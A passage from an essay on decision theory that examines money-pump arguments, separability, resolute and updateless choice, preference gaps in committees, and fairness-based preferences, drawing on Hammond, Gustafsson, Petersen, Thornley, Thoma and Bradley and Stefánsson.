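Gustafsson defends this kind of caution with an argument about trees like the downgrade tree. Giving up A+ and ending with A is an irrational sequence of choices, he says, so at least one choice in it must be irrational. Choosing A over B is not irrational, since the committee doesn't prefer B and A+ is no longer available, so giving up A+ must be. And since the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the agent actually does later, giving up A+ is irrational even if the committee goes on to keep B.

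This kind of caution protects the committee in the downgrade tree, but not in a tree that Gustafsson takes from Hammond. In that tree, the committee first chooses between two pairs of options. One pair is the hotel for free or the mountains for a fee, and the other is the hotel for a fee or the mountains for free. Whichever pair it picks, a committee that ignores its earlier choice might then pay for something it could have had for free.

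With DSM, the committee avoids the loss in both trees. In the four-step pump, only the free hotel and the free mountains are acceptable at the start, so the committee declines the first two offers. It can then take the mountains at step 3 or the hotel at step 4. It will not pay for the mountains at step 4, because that plan was unacceptable at the start. In Hammond's tree, it picks the free option from whichever pair it faces.

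Gustafsson's argument fails against this committee because it assumes separability, which the committee rejects. At a node where only A and B remain, the committee must choose B if it has passed up A+, but could choose either if the tree had started there. Philosophers dispute whether rationality allows the past to matter in this way. The committee satisfies the other two principles in Hammond and Zank's version of consequentialism, at least when there is no risk. It satisfies reduction because it accepts exactly the results it would accept from the full menu, and dynamic consistency because acceptable plans stay acceptable and rejected ones stay rejected.

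### What Petersen proves about DSM

Petersen proves the last point for every finite tree without uncertainty. If an agent follows DSM, a plan is acceptable at one node exactly when the rest of the plan is acceptable at the next node. This holds even for a naive chooser. The agent can reach every strongly maximal end point of the tree and no others, so it never follows a dominated plan.

Under uncertainty, the same result holds for naive choosers on three conditions:

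- The agent evaluates a plan by averaging over the events that might occur, weighted by their probabilities. If it has preference gaps, it does this separately for each of its utility functions.
- Its preferences between plans do not change as it moves through the tree.
- The probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

The last condition would fail if a hotel owner offered a swap only to customers who seemed likely to accept it. Petersen notes that naive choosers with complete preferences need this condition too.

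Sophisticated choosers do not need it. They cannot easily predict a later choice that involves a preference gap, so Petersen uses a method that Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed in 1995. The chooser splits the tree into cases, one for each option it might choose at the gap, solves each case separately, and compares the solutions. It then follows the solution it picked unless it later has a positive reason to deviate.

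Combined with this method, DSM guarantees opportunism but strong maximality does not, because under strong maximality an option can survive each separate comparison and still fail in a comparison of the full menu. The unanimity committee would not have this problem anyway, since an option that is unbeaten on each of two menus is also unbeaten when they are combined. Resolute choosers avoid losses because they pick an acceptable plan at the start and follow it.

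Petersen's proofs under uncertainty assume that the agent has a single set of probabilities, so they apply to a committee whose members want different things but agree on how likely events are.

The committee also has to remember its whole plan, including what it would have chosen on the branch it didn't reach. In the earlier example, the committee chooses between A and B if a coin lands heads, and between opera and jazz if it lands tails. Three plans are unbeaten at the start, namely A with opera, B with opera, and B with jazz. A and jazz each belong to one of these plans, but both members prefer B with opera to A with jazz. If the committee remembered only that A had been acceptable on heads and jazz on tails, it could end up following the dominated plan, A with jazz.

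### Thornley's claim about coherence theorems

In 2023 Thornley argued that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated plans, although writers on advanced AI have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences are complete, transitive, independent and continuous, but the theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

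Thornley thinks money pumps do not establish completeness, because they depend on assumptions such as separability that may be false of advanced agents. An agent has good reason to remember the options it passed up, since doing so protects it from losses and never requires it to act against its preferences. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms, transitivity, independence and continuity, all rely on completeness.

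One critic replied that there is a theorem if we assume completeness, because an agent that has complete preferences and avoids dominated plans must maximise expected utility. The critic added that people often leave out assumptions when they describe a theorem in ordinary language. Thornley accepted the theorem but thought that leaving out completeness was a serious error, since it was the assumption in doubt. They disagree little in substance, and neither position supports deriving completeness from the avoidance of losses alone.

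Hammond's theorem does not show that avoiding losses requires an ordering either. Its axioms restrict how an agent's choices in different trees fit together, and none of them concerns losses. The unanimity committee with DSM has no ordering, yet it avoids dominated plans in every tree it fully understands, so an agent can avoid dominated plans in those trees without satisfying Hammond's axioms.

### Whether memory fills the gaps

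A committee that has given up A+ must choose B over A from then on. An observer who saw only this choice would think the committee preferred B to A. Every decision could add another such apparent preference, until the committee behaves as though it had a complete ordering. Petersen calls this trammelling. A reader raised this worry about Thornley's rule, and Thornley agreed that the agent's preferences could become complete, but only after it had chosen from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

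For trees the agent already knows, Petersen replies with Bradley's distinction between permissible choices, mandatory choices, and the choices the agent actually makes. He imagines a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to go either way. Similarly, the committee could have chosen A+ or B at the start. It could never have chosen A, so it loses no freedom when it has to refuse A later.

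No ordering could permit the same choices. Let B+ be the mountains with a better hotel, worth (0.5, 2.5). From A, A+ and B, the committee accepts A+ or B. From A+, B and B+, it accepts A+ or B+. If an ordering produced these choices, A+ would tie with both B and B+, so B and B+ would tie with each other. But both members prefer B+ to B.

Petersen also considers agents who make several choices and care about the combined result. Suppose the committee chooses between A and B+ this year and between A+ and B next year, and each member adds up the utilities of the two holidays.

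| This year | Next year | First member's total | Second member's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | 3 | 1 |
| A | B | 1 | 2 |
| B+ | A+ | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| B+ | B | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Both members prefer B+ followed by A+ to A followed by B, and the other three plans are unbeaten. If the committee chooses A this year, it must therefore remember that choice and choose A+ next year. If it chooses B+ this year, it can choose either holiday next year.

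Wentworth objected in a comment on Petersen's article that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling". He argued that the agent somehow picks a plan at the start, and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. For the uses he had in mind, the agent's actual behaviour mattered, and it made no difference that another plan had been permissible.

Hammond's theorem concerns the options an agent finds acceptable, any of which it may pick, so Petersen's notion is the relevant one. Wentworth's objection is stronger from the members' point of view. DSM does not specify how the committee should pick between A+ and B. If the committee always picks B, the first member does not benefit from A+ also being permissible.

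Another critic pointed to trees like the upgrade tree, where the committee must swap A for B, despite a preference gap between them, because the swap could lead to A+. Petersen answered that both A+ and B remain permissible as final results. Both are right, since DSM requires the first swap but allows either final result. This is harmless if the committee cares only about which holiday it finally gets, but not if it also wants to remain neutral about each swap.

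### Options that nobody foresaw

Petersen's argument about permissible plans works only if the agent knows which choices it might face. If the committee in the upgrade tree does not know that B can lead to A+, it may keep A and then learn that it could have done better. Petersen attributes this mistake to the committee's ignorance, since an agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between A and B could make it too.

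Unforeseen options can also make the committee choose as if it had no preference gap. Suppose it turns down A+ for B in what it believes is its final decision, then unexpectedly receives an offer to swap B for A. Petersen extends DSM to such cases by adding the new part of the tree to the old one and excluding anything worse than what the agent knew it could have had. Since A is worse than A+, the committee must keep B, although it has no preference between A and B. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling and tries to show that trammelling has limits.

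If the tree grows but leads only to outcomes the agent had already considered, no trammelling occurs. If new outcomes appear, the agent can still choose freely among options it cannot compare, provided no possible option beats any of them. These results assume that preferences are transitive and that the tree has no chance nodes. Petersen expects similar results with chance nodes but does not prove them.

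He also gives a lower bound for cases where the options fall into classes and the agent can compare two options exactly when they belong to the same class. The agent then stays free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes. In the example, the seaside holidays A and A+ form one class and the mountain holiday B forms another, so A+ and B, the best of each class, always remain open.

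The bound does not apply to many unanimity committees, because their options cannot be sorted into classes so that the committee can compare two options exactly when they are in the same class. If the members can also stay at home, which both like less than any holiday, the committee can compare staying at home with A and with B. All three would then have to be in the same class, but the committee cannot compare A with B. The pizza example has the same problem, since both John and David like sausage best and plain cheese least.

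The more general result still applies to these committees. A gap between two options lasts as long as no possible option is better than either of them for both members. Otherwise, the gap may close when the committee turns down a better option. For example, if B+ is possible, the committee may turn it down for A+ and later have to refuse B, so the choice between A+ and B is no longer open.

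## Whether passed-up options and unrealised events may count

Both committees can avoid losses by letting the past affect their choices. The unanimity committee refuses the basic hotel (A) because it already passed up the better one (A+), and Alice and Bob move to Atlanta because Bob nearly got a job in California. Separability forbids both policies, since neither A+ nor California is still available when the choice arises. If rationality requires separability, the committees avoid losses only by being irrational in another way.

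### The case for looking only ahead

Hammond's reason for separability is that an agent who has reached a node can affect only what lies beyond it. An example that Howard Raiffa gave in 1968, which Lotito retells, appeals to the same thought. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and at nine o'clock you draw one. If it is orange, you get a prize Q. If it is white, you choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Raiffa asks two questions:

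- After a white ball, would your choice depend on what Q had been?
- If you had to announce your choice at 8:55, would it differ from the one you would make at 9:05?

Anyone who answers no to both questions has to satisfy independence. The announcement at 8:55 is the first Allais decision when Q is $1 million and the second when Q is nothing. The usual Allais preferences violate independence, so anyone who has them must answer yes to at least one question. A yes to the first means giving up separability, and a yes to the second means giving up dynamic consistency. The example is persuasive if Q already seems irrelevant once the ball is white, but it gives no further reason to think Q is irrelevant.

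Gustafsson's version of the principle, Decision-Tree Separability, is that whether an option is rational at a node does not depend on any part of the tree that the agent can no longer reach. The money pumps in *Money-Pump Arguments* rely on it, because Gustafsson predicts an agent's later choices from its preferences among the options still open. He defends the principle mainly by criticising the alternatives. He finds six versions of resolute choice in the literature and argues that none of them protects an agent from a money-pump argument.

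### Gustafsson's objections to keeping a plan

If Alice and Bob compare the two cities afresh after the California offer fails, they prefer Boston. Five of the six versions give different accounts of how they might still keep to their plan for Atlanta:

- Counter-preferential: they prefer Boston and move to Atlanta anyway.
- Revision: adopting the plan changes their preferences, so they now prefer Atlanta.
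- Constraint: adopting the plan makes them unable to choose Boston.
- Second-order: they still prefer Boston, but a further preference for being steadfast prevails.
- Fine-grained: they prefer "Atlanta, having kept to the plan" to "Boston, having abandoned it".

Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's own preference, provided that the outcomes describe everything one cares about. If the couple prefers Boston all things considered, it has no remaining reason to choose Atlanta. David Gauthier had suggested that the plan itself supplies a reason, because following it gives an agent a better prospect than it would have had without the plan. But once the offer has failed, the couple is choosing between Atlanta and Boston, which it prefers, and not between having planned and not having planned.

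Revision avoids this objection, but the couple gives up its original preferences. If they have to do that to avoid a loss, those preferences seem to have been at fault, as the money-pump argument concluded. Changing one's preferences is also an extra option that belongs in the tree, and so is constraining one's later choices. Homer's Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or free, and these were different options. Alice and Bob could likewise sign a binding contract, but they would then be in a different tree, and would not have shown how to avoid the loss in the original one.

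Gustafsson argues that a preference for steadfastness should already be part of the couple's overall preferences, which turns the second-order version into the fine-grained one. He rejects the fine-grained version because having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it, and because a lost opportunity is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this restricts what a rational agent may care about, whereas a purely formal decision theory would accept any consistent preferences.

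The restriction needs more support in the couple's case. Alice and Bob may choose Atlanta because Bob had a good chance of California and Alice got little from it, which does not require them to value their plan for its own sake. To dismiss that reason, Gustafsson needs the further premise that an unrealised chance cannot matter, which is very close to the principle he is defending.

### Risks already borne

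Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objected that Hammond-style arguments are circular. An agent who violates independence does not value the branches of a lottery separately. Requiring this agent to ignore branches once chance has ruled them out imposes a separability that the agent never accepted. For Machina, a risk that the agent ran but did not materialise is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but not therefore irrelevant.

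Lotito shows how to put this into a formula. Let V be the function by which the agent ranks whole lotteries, and take the first Allais decision, in which the agent has an 89% chance of $1 million and an 11% chance of reaching a choice. At the choice node, Machina's agent compares

V(89% $1 million, 11% $1 million) with V(89% $1 million, 11% gamble)

even though the 89% chance is over. These are the lotteries it compared at the start, so it ranks them the same way and carries out its plan. Alice and Bob would do the same by keeping the 80% chance of California in their calculation after the offer had failed.

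Machina's construction proves that an agent can violate independence and still be dynamically consistent. It takes the agent's preferences over whole lotteries as given and derives the later preferences from them, so it does not show that the agent has a good reason to count the risks it has borne. The choice also depends on where the tree begins. If an analyst starts the couple's tree on the morning after the rejection, the same formula selects Boston.

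Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat that she cannot divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to either, but would rather toss a coin than simply give it to one of them. Abigail wins the toss. If the mother considered only what could still happen, she would again prefer a toss to handing over the treat, and so would toss for ever. Instead she now prefers to give it to Abigail, which seems rational.

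The mother's preferences resemble those of the product committee, which ranks the seaside (A) and the mountains (B) equally but prefers a coin toss between them. Gustafsson replies that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. The mother can then choose by considering only the outcomes she can still reach. Gustafsson accepts her concern for fairness because he thinks it is rational, but rejects concern for one's past plans as irrational. His disagreement with Machina is therefore partly about which facts belong in an outcome.

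Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, found Machina's objection compelling and looked for a weaker requirement that would survive it. Their "weak consequentialism" requires that if a node still offers a prospect that was among the best at the start, and offers nothing that was not available then, taking that prospect must be acceptable. The agent has had no disappointing loss or elating gain, so it has no apparent reason to choose differently.

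A committee that carries out plans made by the product rule violates even weak consequentialism. Suppose it can take A, toss a coin between A and B, or play a game. Tails in the game gives it B, while heads lets it choose between A and a fresh coin toss between A and B. The best prospect at the start is an even chance of each holiday, for which the product of the members' expected utilities is 0.5. The committee can get this by playing the game and choosing A on heads. After heads, the fresh toss offers the same even chance of each holiday, so weak consequentialism makes it acceptable. But a plan to toss again would give the committee A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4, for expected utilities of 0.25 and 1.5 and a product of 0.375. A committee that keeps to its best plan therefore has to refuse the second toss, as the mother does.

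For lotteries over money, Gul and Lantto prove that a dynamically consistent agent with continuous preferences that favour better odds meets their requirement exactly when its preferences satisfy betweenness: if two lotteries tie, every mixture of them ties with both. Betweenness is weaker than independence and allows many of the violations of independence that people commit in experiments. Gul and Lantto set the mother's case aside because it arises from fairness and an indivisible prize, which they consider less relevant to a theory of choice under uncertainty. That is reasonable for a single investor, but a committee that uses the product rule to be fair will face such cases regularly.

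### McClennen's practical defence

McClennen defends resolute choice by pointing to its results. The resolute agent treats its evaluation at the start as, in a phrase Lotito quotes, "dispositive of evaluation in the future". In the example of the ticket for $2,401, this agent gets the prospect it ranked highest, whereas the sophisticated chooser settles for the ticket. McClennen agrees with Hammond that ending up with the worse prospect is a failure, but thinks an agent can avoid it without changing its preferences.

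Teddy Seidenfeld, another critic of Hammond's argument, denies that it is a failure. An agent who knows that it will abandon the better plan cannot choose that plan, so it has not missed an available option. McClennen thinks the plan is available, since only the agent's own later choice stands in the way. They disagree about separability: the plan is unavailable if the agent must follow its preferences among the remaining options, but available if its first evaluation can settle the later choice. The better results of resolute choice do not resolve this disagreement, because they are better according to the agent's initial ranking, and the question is why that ranking should still govern.

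McClennen explained in different ways how an agent follows through on a plan. Gustafsson cites McClennen's work for three of the versions above: revised preferences, second-order preferences for steadfastness, and outcomes that include whether the agent kept to its plan.

### Thoma's dilemma

The philosopher Johanna Thoma traces this stalemate to an ambiguity about an agent's ends. Instrumental rationality is taking the best means to one's ends, whatever they are, so a critic must specify which of the agent's attitudes count as ends. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Thoma considers Frieda, who has the usual Allais preferences. In the second Allais decision, Frieda wants to commit in advance to the gamble for $5 million, but if she reaches the choice she will take the certain $1 million.

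Suppose Frieda's attitudes to lotteries are among her ends. If only the lotteries still open to her at each moment matter, she is right to take the million, even though she thereby gave herself a poor lottery at the start. If only the lotteries open at the start matter, she should gamble, even though she would now prefer the million. Neither conflict is a defect on the view that produces it. Hammond's argument requires her both to choose what she prefers among the remaining options and to end up with what she would have picked in advance. Thoma argues that each requirement is plausible on only one of these views of her ends. If both kinds of attitude count, Frieda has a reason to compromise between them, but no reason to change her preferences so that the two agree.

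A more worrying result for Frieda is that she will pay a small fee to commit herself to the gamble if she can. She could have had the same gamble for free by declining the commitment and then gambling, so she is worse off by the fee whichever ticket wins. This counts as a failure if outcomes are her only ends. But then her preferences between lotteries are only ways of pursuing good outcomes, and more than one way may be reasonable. Thoma gives the example of the Cookie Monster, who cares only about how many cookies it eats and must choose between 40 cookies and a coin toss for 100. Either choice seems to serve its desire for cookies. Frieda may therefore gamble when the time comes, against her preference at that moment, without failing any of her ends. She then avoids the fee and keeps her Allais preferences.

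The second half of this argument relies on what Thoma calls a presumption of permissiveness. We should presume that different attitudes to risk can serve the same ends equally well unless someone shows otherwise. A defender of expected utility will reply that the best gamble for given ends is the one with the highest expected value, and that agents who choose differently pursue their ends badly. Thoma puts the burden of proof on that defender, and the arguments from decision trees were supposed to meet it.

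The product committee can use only part of the dilemma. Thoma does not permit violations of state-wise dominance, the rule that an agent should prefer one lottery to another if it gives a better outcome whatever happens. Let C be a city break worth 0.4 to each member. Its product is 0.16, so the committee prefers C to both A and B, whose products are 0. Yet it prefers a coin toss between A and B, with a product of 0.5, to C, even though it ranks both possible results of the toss below C.

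If the committee's ranking of outcomes is its only end, this is a mistake on Thoma's own account, so the committee has to say that fair chances are an end in themselves. Thoma describes a similar case, in which someone tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy, and declines to add free extra candy for only one of them because that would make their chances unequal. Once such attitudes count as ends, the committee can defend itself with the first half of the dilemma, but Thoma thinks that nobody can then defend even state-wise dominance as a general requirement of instrumental rationality.

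### The offer of a switch to Boston

After the California offer fails, someone could offer to let the couple switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant answers that they will decline because they do not want to switch. Bob does very well in the possible worlds where he gets the job, so he can accept a loss in this one. This is "updateless" reasoning, in which an agent keeps judging its policy as a whole after learning which possibilities came about.

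Garrabrant's argument goes further than resolute choice. It also covers a case in which the couple receive the offer but never discuss a fallback, and the money for the job disappears overnight. They might still choose Atlanta because they would have chosen it if they had thought about it in advance. They made no earlier plan, so Gustafsson's objection to valuing plans for their own sake does not apply. But Garrabrant has to assume that a move to California that never happens can make up for Bob's loss in Atlanta. Even if they had made a plan, Bob could accept that it was fair at the time and still deny that he is now being compensated.

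*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) makes a broader case for such agents, arguing that an agent who drops separability can violate independence, keep to its plans and avoid money pumps. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to derive from the other postulates before discovering consistent geometries without it. It also quotes a 2022 comment in which Garrabrant wrote that every known argument for utility assumes that, after an observation, "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently".

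Thornley replied with Gustafsson's objection that resolute agents either act against their preferences or change them. The author answered that the agent does neither, because its preferences are about the whole course of events and never change. A conflict appears only if a critic ranks the remaining options as though the tree began at the current choice. This answer is consistent, but it describes an agent for whom unrealised possibilities matter without showing that they should.

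Other readers doubted the essay's main example, ergodicity economics, a programme in which agents maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth. One pointed out that agents who satisfy independence also stick to their plans, so the author needed a case where a fresh evaluation would favour a different choice. Alice and Bob provide such a case. The same reader argued that an agent who violates separability picks something that satisfies its preferences less than another available choice would. This is true of its preferences among the remaining options, but a couple that ranks whole policies can reply that choosing Boston would satisfy its preferences less.

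### Whether choices at different times have to agree

All these arguments treat the agent at the start and the agent at the later node as one decision-maker. The philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, from 2015, treats them as separate. Anthony DiGiovanni applies the idea to updateless reasoning in an essay, which argues that you today and you tomorrow are separate decision-makers who mostly share values but have different evidence. On this view, tomorrow's decision-maker should choose the best action given what they know then. If the two choices together produce a certain loss, neither choice need have been irrational, because neither decision-maker was choosing the sequence.

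This view allows the couple to plan on Atlanta and later move to Boston, and the unanimity committee to give up A+ for B in March and B for A in April. It supports separability but does not help Hammond or Gustafsson, whose arguments also need the premise that an agent's choices must fit together over time. Without that premise, Hammond cannot derive independence, and a loss spread over several choices does not show that the agent's preferences are irrational.

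DiGiovanni considers the objection that people follow through on intentions all the time. He answers that usually nothing relevant has changed since they formed the intention, or that something makes following through attractive when the time comes. For example, someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym may find that leaving would feel worse than exercising. An intention alone does not bind a later self, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it. He accepts that an earlier self should bind a later one when it really can, and that it may even be useful to convince oneself that updateless reasoning is correct.

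Time-slice rationality is more plausible for committees than for people, because the members who meet in April may not be the ones who met in March. But the members who go on the holiday bear the loss whichever meeting caused it, so they have a reason to set up rules that make later meetings take earlier ones into account, even if a later meeting could ignore those rules without being irrational.

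### A plan that only breaks ties

The sixth version of resolute choice, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, is the one that fits the unanimity committee. Under it, an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. A committee that swapped A+ for B, planning to stop there, therefore keeps B when offered A. It does so without acting against a preference, changing one or losing the ability to choose. Dynamic Strong Maximality has the same advantage.

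Gustafsson objects that it would not be irrational to depart from the plan either. When the committee made its plan, it excluded A only because A+ was better, not because A was worse than B, and A+ is no longer available. In comments on a similar proposal, he adds that avoiding money pumps cannot by itself justify such a policy, because an agent can also avoid them by having complete preferences.

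The first objection is right that the committee's preferences give it no reason to choose B over A. But they also give it no reason to choose A over B, and it has to choose somehow. It could toss a coin, ask the chair or follow the plan in the minutes of its last meeting. Following the plan is no worse by the committee's own ranking, and it prevents a loss that both members would regret. So Gustafsson has shown that the committee may depart from its plan, but not that there is anything wrong with keeping to it. The second objection shows that the committee needs another reason for leaving its preferences incomplete. It has one if completing them would mean overruling a member on a question the two members have never settled.

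Gustafsson grants that the Conservative Approach violates his version of separability only if rationality requires following it. A committee could therefore adopt it as a standing policy and agree with him that either choice would be rational. He would still call it irrational to give up A+, whatever the committee does later. This is hard to accept for a committee whose secretary reliably enforces the minutes, since the committee's later choice determines whether giving up A+ is safe. Hammond's separability is stricter in one respect, because it applies to the agent's own standards. A policy that makes A unacceptable once A+ has been given up therefore violates it, whether or not the committee regards the policy as rationally required.

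The product committee cannot use its plan as a tie-breaker, because when Alice and Bob compare the cities afresh, their rule ranks Boston well above Atlanta. To keep to the plan, they have to override that ranking or deny that it represents their preferences. Thornley's position reflects this difference, since he rejects separability for agents with preference gaps but used Gustafsson's objection against resolute agents who violate independence. The two views are compatible, because an agent with gaps that remembers what it passed up and plans ahead never has to act against its preferences.

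The contrast is smaller from the members' point of view. Keeping to the best plan never puts the couple in one city when both partners prefer the other city. If both preferred Boston after a failed offer, making Boston the fallback would have raised each partner's expected utility from the start, and so the product of the two utilities. But Alice still prefers Atlanta, so one partner gets the city they prefer and the other does not, whether the couple keeps its plan or abandons it. Similarly, one member of the unanimity committee loses whether it ends up with A or B.

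| When it keeps to its plan | Unanimity committee | Product committee |
|---|---|---|
| Do options it passed up affect its choice? | Yes | No |
| Do events that did not occur affect its choice? | Yes, where it has a gap | Yes |
| Can it choose against its fresh ranking of the remaining options? | No | Yes |
| Can it choose something that every member likes less than another remaining option? | No | No |

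The unanimity committee therefore departs from separability in more kinds of situation. It has to remember A+ and also what it would have done if a coin had landed the other way, as in the opera and jazz example.

But each of these departures is less drastic, because the committee uses the past only to settle what its preferences leave open. The couple can make its own departure equally mild by no longer ranking the cities afresh and ranking only whole policies. Choosing Atlanta then doesn't go against any of the couple's preferences, but they have to convince Bob, who is about to move there, that his lost chance of California still counts in his favour.

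## Caring about how a result comes about

Alice and Bob can defend moving to Atlanta only if Bob's 80% chance of a job in California was worth something to him even though the offer failed. The economist Peter Diamond raised the same issue in 1967 with a simpler case, in which a decision-maker must give one good to one of two equally deserving claimants and can flip a fair coin to choose between them.

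### Diamond's coin

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, call the claimants Robbie and Bobbie. The decision-maker can give the good to either of them or let the coin decide, and does not mind which of them ends up with it. The outcome table lists what Robbie gets and then what Bobbie gets:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Robbie | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
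| Give it to Bobbie | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Toss the coin | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

In every cell one claimant has the good and the other does not, so the decision-maker finds all six outcomes equally good. State dominance implies that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state of the world. By this rule, tossing the coin is no better than picking Robbie. Diamond thought tossing the coin was better because it was fairer, and he used the case against John Harsanyi's utilitarianism, which ranks all three options equally.

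The difference appears in the table of chances:

| Option | Robbie's chance | Bobbie's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Robbie | 1 | 0 |
| Give it to Bobbie | 0 | 1 |
| Toss the coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the coin lands heads, Bobbie gets the good, just as if the decision-maker had picked Bobbie outright. The toss is fairer only because Robbie would have won on tails. Anyone who prefers the toss therefore cannot assess the options one state at a time, which Savage's sure-thing principle requires. The product committee has this preference too.

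Bradley and Stefánsson explain the preference for the toss by suggesting that chances have diminishing marginal value, so that going from no chance to a half chance is worth more than going from a half chance to certainty. Two half chances are then worth more than one certainty, whereas they would be worth the same if a half chance were worth exactly half as much as the good. Suppose, for illustration, that a chance c is worth √c. Picking a claimant then has a total value of 1, while the toss has a total value of 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41. Bradley and Stefánsson think that rationality permits this attitude but does not require it.

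### Keeping to the result of the toss

After the coin lands in Diamond's case, the decision-maker has no reason to depart from the plan, because both outcomes are equally good. Bradley and Stefánsson create a conflict by adding a small loss and a third claimant, whom we can call Grace. The decision-maker can give Robbie the whole good, or toss a coin between Bobbie and Grace and give the winner slightly less, say 0.95. Whichever way the coin lands, the winner gets less than Robbie would have got. But if the loss is small enough, the decision-maker still prefers the toss because it spreads the chances. With the square-root values, the toss is worth about 1.34 and giving the good to Robbie is worth 1.

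Now suppose that the decision-maker can still give the good to Robbie after the coin has landed. The argument against a preference for fairness then runs as follows:

1. By reduction, the decision-maker ranks plans as in a single choice, and so plans to toss the coin and reward the winner.
2. By separability, which Bradley and Stefánsson call "Consequentialism", the decision-maker chooses after the toss as if it had never happened. A whole good for Robbie is better than 0.95 for someone else, so Robbie gets it.
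3. The decision-maker therefore abandons the plan on heads and on tails.
4. A sophisticated decision-maker foresees this and gives the good to Robbie without a toss. If reduction holds, giving it to Robbie must then be the right answer in the single choice too.

The fourth step could be a reason to reject reduction. Bradley and Stefánsson think this would be too pessimistic, because people often use coins to treat each other fairly and then respect the result. They reject the second step instead. The toss benefited Bobbie and Grace by giving each a chance, and part of this benefit remains however the coin lands. Giving the good to Robbie afterwards would destroy that remaining benefit. A sophisticated decision-maker can predict that this reason will still apply after the toss, and so can expect to carry out the plan. Wlodek Rabinowicz calls this combination of foresight and resolution "wise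 choice".

If the decision-maker gives Robbie the good after the coin lands heads, Bobbie may never have had the benefit of a half chance. Bobbie had that chance only if the decision-maker was going to respect the coin. If Robbie was going to get the good either way, the toss made no difference and Bobbie had no chance. This argument is weaker if the decision-maker normally respects the coin and lapses only once, because Bobbie then did have a good chance beforehand, and the lapse does not change that.

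The same view gives Machina's mother a reason not to toss again, because a policy of tossing again after heads would have given Bobbie only a one-in-four chance and Grace a three-in-four chance. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention another explanation, that Bobbie owns the good after winning it, so Grace no longer has a claim to it.

This gives Alice and Bob a better argument for Atlanta. Under their plan, Bob had an 80% chance of California and Alice had a 20% chance of Atlanta. Bob had his chance whatever they do after the offer fails, but if they were always going to switch to Boston, Alice never had hers. Switching would deny Alice her benefit from the plan after Bob has already had his.

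### Why risk and ambiguity are different

Bradley and Stefánsson do not extend this defence to people who dislike unknown probabilities. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or green in unknown proportion. The chance of winning depends on the colours a person bets on:

| Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
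| Red or green | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or green | 2/3 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on black or green to a bet on red or green. In both cases they choose the bet with the known chance of winning. The sure-thing principle rules out this pattern, because adding green to both bets should not change which is better.

In a two-stage version, people first learn whether the ball is green, and choose between red and black only if it is not. Once they know that it is not green, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. Neither bet has a known chance any more, and whether green would have won no longer matters. Insisting on the original plan would ignore what they have learned. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that people should foresee this, and may rank the plans differently from the corresponding single bets.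 They therefore reject reduction here and keep separability. Hill had made the similar point that someone facing the tree knows that relevant information is coming, while someone placing a single bet does not.

They treat the Allais paradox the same way. Someone who wants to avoid the risk of getting nothing, or the regret that would follow, can do so after surviving the first draw by taking the certain million, whether the other tickets would have paid $1 million or nothing. Such a person should plan to take the million in both trees, even if they would prefer the 10% chance of $5 million in a single choice.

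### Declining free information

A decision-maker who tosses a coin to be fair must decide who wins on heads before knowing how it landed. Someone who already knows that it landed heads, and then announces that heads means Bobbie wins, has picked Bobbie. The decision-maker should therefore want to assign heads and tails first, and should refuse to look at the coin until that is done, even if looking is free. An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to refuse free information that affects only its choice, so critics treat such refusals as a sign of irrationality.

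Bradley and Stefánsson answer that this begs the question. If people may value equal chances, they may also protect them. They agree with the economist Marciano Siniscalchi that "information aversion" is a misleading name, since the decision-maker avoids information only when it would defeat a purpose.

The answer is convincing for a coin, because its result has no bearing on who should have the good. It is less convincing for Ellsberg's urn, where the news that the ball is not green bears on the odds of the bet. If Alice and Bob would choose a fallback afresh after hearing about the job, they have a reason to pay to delay the news until they have signed a contract for Atlanta. That reason comes from choosing afresh rather than from caring about fairness, because the news can do no harm once they have a plan that they reliably keep.

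### Lotteries whose stages matter

In 1978 David Kreps and Evan Porteus published a theory of agents who care when uncertainty is resolved. In *Time, Hope, and Independence*, Faria (2016) works through their example of an agent who gets 5 now and either 0 or 10 later, depending on a coin toss. The payments arrive on the same dates whether the coin is tossed now or later. The agent's utility for the two payments is the square root of their sum, so it is either √5 ≈ 2.24 or √15 ≈ 3.87. To value the lottery today, the agent squares the expected utility of the later period.

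- If the toss takes place later, the expected utility in the later period is (2.24 + 3.87)/2, or about 3.05. Squaring the unrounded average gives 9.33.
- If the toss takes place now, the agent enters the later period knowing the total. Squaring the two utilities gives 5 and 15, with an average of 10.

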